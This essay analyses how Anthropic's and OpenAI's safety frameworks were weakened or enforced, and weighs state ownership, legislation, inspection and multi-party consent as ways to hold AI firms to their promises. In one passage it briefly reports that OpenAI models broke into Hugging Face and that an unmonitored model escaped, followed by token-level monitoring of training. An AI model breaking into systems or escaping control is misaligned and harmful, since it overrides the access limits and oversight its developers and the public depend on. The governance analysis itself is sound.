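Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, under which it would not release a model it rated above "medium" risk.

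OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasiveness, although some recent models had already reached "medium" in that category.

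OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the changes as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. That description is partly fair. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it also said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it said so little about how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. Rivalry best explains the clause about competitors, since that clause refers to nothing else.

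Anthropic's own changes that spring are harder to explain. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard so that it no longer had to guard against sophisticated employees who might steal a model. The company argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. That may have been a sound reassessment of the threat, but it also removed one of the hardest requirements just before Anthropic had to meet it, when the standard took effect later that month.

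The larger change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had shown little interest in regulating, and no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report's judgment that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible." According to Firstpost, Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

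Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 billion and reduces the expected loss from an AI disaster by $1.5 billion for each of two rivals. A developer that adopts it alone loses $500 million, while its rival gains $1.5 billion at no cost. If both adopt it, each pays $2 billion and gains $3 billion, but neither will adopt it first.

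Anthropic replaced the old promise with new ones that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay further work until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its serious competitors can make such a case, it will match their safeguards and delay until it does. It does not promise to delay in a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, although it says it would strongly consider a pause. Anthropic conceded that it had not yet faced such a race, which means it gave up the old promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

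Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use on the same day, but the rewrite was already under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal under the new policy that the company had set on February 19. The Pentagon also wanted different limits removed, and Anthropic refused to remove them. Washington influenced the rewrite more indirectly, by leaving Anthropic's rivals under no legal obligation to match its safeguards.

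Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some that no laboratory's commitments were worth anything. The record since then is mixed. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show the full reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised only that at least 200 employees would see them. Anthropic's new goals are not binding, but in October it completed one of them, an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early.

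New evidence had a stronger effect on OpenAI. In August 2026, soon after its models broke into Hugging Face, the company found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On August 18 it announced that it was rewriting its framework. It had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

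OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models. The system checks every token a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing needed, so a training run that took ten weeks would take twelve on the same chips. OpenAI had not monitored the model that escaped because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what the model could do. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release.

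These measures came from a company whose earlier framework let it relax when rivals did, so written commitments are a poor guide to what a firm will do after a scare. Outsiders also do not always know who is responsible for keeping those commitments. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

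### When a state wants fewer limits, or more

A government that wants fewer limits on how it uses AI can buy from another firm. A firm that refuses loses the sale, and the public gains little if a competitor accepts the same work. The Pentagon also made threats when it excluded Anthropic, but the prospect of losing sales can put pressure on firms without them.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The employees could hold Google to that promise because it could not easily replace them and feared they would leave. Google dropped the promise in February 2025, when two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work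 together for national security. By December the military was using Google's Gemini on its new AI platform. No public evidence shows that officials asked for the change, and they may not have needed to ask because Google's competitors were already taking military contracts.

Governments that want stricter limits have to control something the firm needs, such as a license or access to a market. American officials used export controls this way when they restricted Fable 5, and the EU can limit access to its customers. Laws also change how firms write their promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it met California's law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. It kept its Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can still change those practices by itself, but it now needs a regulator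 to tolerate any drop below the legal minimum.

According to GovAI, the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. Legislators wrote the duty to publish a framework into law, but not Anthropic's promise to pause. That duty remained in force after Anthropic abandoned the promise.

### Hosts that relax their conditions

Places that want a firm's investment may offer it looser rules, and the firm gains most from this while it can still move its assets. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads."

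In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The governor suspended the tests after the crash. Federal investigators named the safety driver's inattention as the main cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing causes. California mostly required permits and reporting, which might not have prevented the crash but would have given officials more information and an easier way to stop the tests earlier.

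Companies cannot move a data center, but they can install their next generation of chips elsewhere. Every few years, then, the states that host data centers face the same temptation Arizona did, to relax safety rules to attract companies. Supplier states face it too if they fear that customers will buy from someone else. The United States has already dropped most of its security conditions for approved buyers in the UAE.

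### Accepting the state's terms for protection

A firm may also accept more state control because it wants the state's help, as American nuclear companies did in the 1950s. Manufacturers and utilities would not build commercial reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. They accepted federal licensing and inspection, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, with the government covering $500 million of it. Congress has raised the cap many times but has kept a limit on liability. This arrangement let companies insure their reactors and gave the public federal inspection, but it also left the public with part of the risk.

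AI firms may seek similar protection by giving the government shares. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) calls a small state holding a form of "political insurance," perhaps cheaper for a company than antitrust action or harsh regulation. Besides OpenAI's reported offer of 5%, he mentions reports that India's government might take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support.

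Suppose the US government owned 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, and blocking a dangerous release would reduce the company's value by 4%. The government's stake would lose $2 billion. That is a small sum for a national budget, but officials responsible for the holding would have a reason to argue against the block. Kalash would therefore put the shares in a fund with limited or no voting rights, kept separate from the ministries that buy and regulate AI. He would also rule out any exemption from safety, liability or competition law. These barriers would preserve the regulator's independence, but they would make the shares worth less to the firm as insurance.

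### Would public ownership make AI safer?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the government to nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies fail. They argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that both developers began with safety missions and then gave in to market incentives. They doubt that the business can last, because models lose their value within months, the best ones perform alike, and competitors give similar models away.

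If investors give up on the AI companies, Schneier and Sanders would split them in two. Research would go to something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress, and computing would become a regulated utility like water or electricity. The laboratories could train fewer models and publish how they work, since they would not be competing for investors. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff, and the highest-paid researchers would have to accept government salaries or leave.

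Their plan applies only after a market collapse, when the government could buy the companies cheaply, so it would do nothing about safety while investors remained enthusiastic. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) proposes using the Defense Production Act to seize the companies now without paying their owners. Neither the current act nor the Constitution would allow this.

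Ackerman objects to Anthropic's draft bill because it would let regulators block a model only if the model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. California's law uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. Ordinary liability law would still cover smaller harms, unless the federal bill displaced it too.

Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejecting small public stakes as well as outright ownership because he thinks both rest on the idea that AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, whereas markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try and fail. He would handle the risks with general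 regulation and broad taxes.

Competition may well produce better products, but Thierer's argument does not solve Anthropic's problem, because a market does not reward a firm for a safeguard that mostly benefits other people. His answer depends on general regulation, and as of 2026 Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI safety.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more listed companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), with foreign citizens and governments free to buy shares. A government would regulate the companies and could block a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalize them or impose punitive taxes.

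Bostrom calculates that an American state project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. He estimates a Gini coefficient, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, of about 0.96 for such a project and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. The gap is modest and depends on his estimate of how unequally people hold shares.

Bostrom's main safety claim is that rivals who own part of a project have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. If only one company existed, it could also slow down without losing its lead. He admits that with several companies, if one held back a harmful product, another might sell it instead.

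His plan works only if investors believe the government's promise. To protect investors, he borrows ideas from oil and mining companies that worked in unstable countries, such as treaties, foreign holding companies and assets spread over several territories. He also suggests a technical lock. Nine countries, for example, could each hold a key, and the data centers would run only while at least four of them kept sending a signal, so it would take six countries to shut them down.

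These protections can undermine safety as well as support it. A government that cannot seize a company's overseas data centers may also be unable to shut them down after an accident. The next government can also break a promise not to nationalize. Oil companies were given such promises, which held mainly where governments had a lot to lose by breaking them.

### Safety when the state runs the industry

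Gas flaring is a rough test of whether state companies behave more responsibly. Oil wells also bring up natural gas, which producers without a pipeline often burn off, polluting the air and wasting fuel. World Bank estimates based on satellite images put global flaring at about 148 billion cubic meters in 2023. Dividing each country's flaring by its oil output gives about 2 cubic meters per barrel in the United States, where private companies produce the oil, about 11 in Iraq and over 20 in Venezuela. The figure is below 1 in Saudi Arabia, where the state company produces almost all the oil.

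Norway does better still, and the state owns two-thirds of its largest producer, Equinor. Norway has allowed flaring only for safety reasons since the early 1970s and has taxed it since 1991. So state ownership is compatible with both very good and very bad results. These national figures don't isolate the effect of ownership, because the countries also differ in pipelines and wealth, and foreign companies operate some of the Iraqi fields.

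American power and water utilities allow a closer comparison, because the same laws apply to public and private ones. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in 2016 that publicly owned power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break the Clean Air Act. They were also 20% more likely to commit the most serious violations, and regulators were 20% less likely to fine them. Taxpayers or customers pay a public utility's fines, and one agency has limited power to punish another.

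The strongest evidence against state operation comes from nuclear weapons. From 1944 the US government produced plutonium at Hanford, a site in Washington State that it owned and hired private contractors to run. In December 1949 the operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment now known as the Green Run. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a commercial power plant, released about 15 curies. People living downwind of Hanford did not learn of the experiment until 1986. In 2025 the Energy Department estimated that finishing the cleanup of Hanford would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion.

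The Atomic Energy Commission ran the weapons sites, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and gave commercial reactors an independent regulator, but the weapons sites continued to supervise themselves. In 1988 Congress finally created an outside board to examine them, but the board can only recommend changes.

Government programs can also be very safe. By its own count, the US Navy has run nuclear reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. A single director runs the program for an eight-year term and can therefore outlast the president who appointed them. But NASA, which Schneier and Sanders would count among the public successes, lost two space shuttles and 14 astronauts in 135 flights. Investigators of the first loss found that managers had been under pressure to keep to the launch schedule, even though NASA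 has no shareholders.

Private ownership doesn't guarantee safety either. BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers in 2010. Secrecy and self-supervision seem to do more damage than either state or private ownership. A state AI laboratory would probably operate in secret, supervise itself and face schedule pressure from competition with China. Norway kept its oil company, regulator and ministry separate, but copying that design has not always worked. Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller compared ten oil-producing countries in 2011 and found that Nigeria had separated these functions with poor results, while Saudi Arabia did well without separating them.

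### Putting a promise into law

A statute stops a company from dropping a safety commitment at will, but how well it deters violations depends on the penalty. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, so even if inspectors caught every breach, the fine alone would not deter a company from skipping a $5 million test. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be enough to deter it.

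The drawback of a statute is that it is hard to update. In April 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates research, five weeks after publishing it, and it revised the threshold again in July. It also rewrote its threshold for novel biological weapons in May. A law containing the February definitions would soon have been out of date, and legislators rarely amend laws that quickly. Congress could instead write the duty to keep risk low into law and let an agency update the tests, as it does for nuclear reactors. But it is easier for a president to influence an agency than to get a statute repealed.

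Both companies now ask for legislation, which would also bind their rivals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports government tests before release and collective action among developers to pace the technology. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). This support fits the example of the $2 billion safeguard, where each developer gains if the law makes both adopt it. A company can still ask for a law while lobbying for a weak one.

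### Outside inspection and published results

Inspection raises p, the chance that someone discovers a breach. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every commercial power plant and publishes their reports. It charges each reactor about $5 million a year, a small amount for a business that earns hundreds of millions.

AI has nothing as strong. Anthropic publishes redacted risk reports, such as its August *Risk Report* (2026). It must get an outside review only if its trustees ask for one, or if a report covers a model that could automate its research and the company has removed information that outsiders need to judge the risk. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive nearly the whole report and have 30 days to publish their opinion. But Anthropic chooses them, subject to the trustees' approval, and can act before they finish.

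Besides paying fees, inspected companies would lose time and some secrecy. A 30-day review before each major release would use up much of a lead of a few months, and every reviewer is another person who could leak a company's methods. In return, published results would give companies information about their competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether its conditional promises apply. If inspectors reported on every developer, each could safely promise to match the others.

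### Several parties who must all agree

A promise is also harder to undo if several independent parties must consent. Anthropic requires this only in part. If it wants to justify going ahead by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and its trustees must both approve the report. But the board can change the policy itself after consulting the trustees, who choose some of the directors but cannot formally block the change.

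Suppose instead that five parties had to approve any loosening. If each decided independently and was equally likely to agree or refuse, all five would agree only about 3% of the time. Requiring unanimity to tighten a rule would block needed improvements just as often, so it makes sense to require everyone's consent to loosen a rule but let any one party tighten it. However, if each of the five had a 5% chance of wrongly ordering a halt in a given year, the company would face at least one needless halt in about 23% of years.
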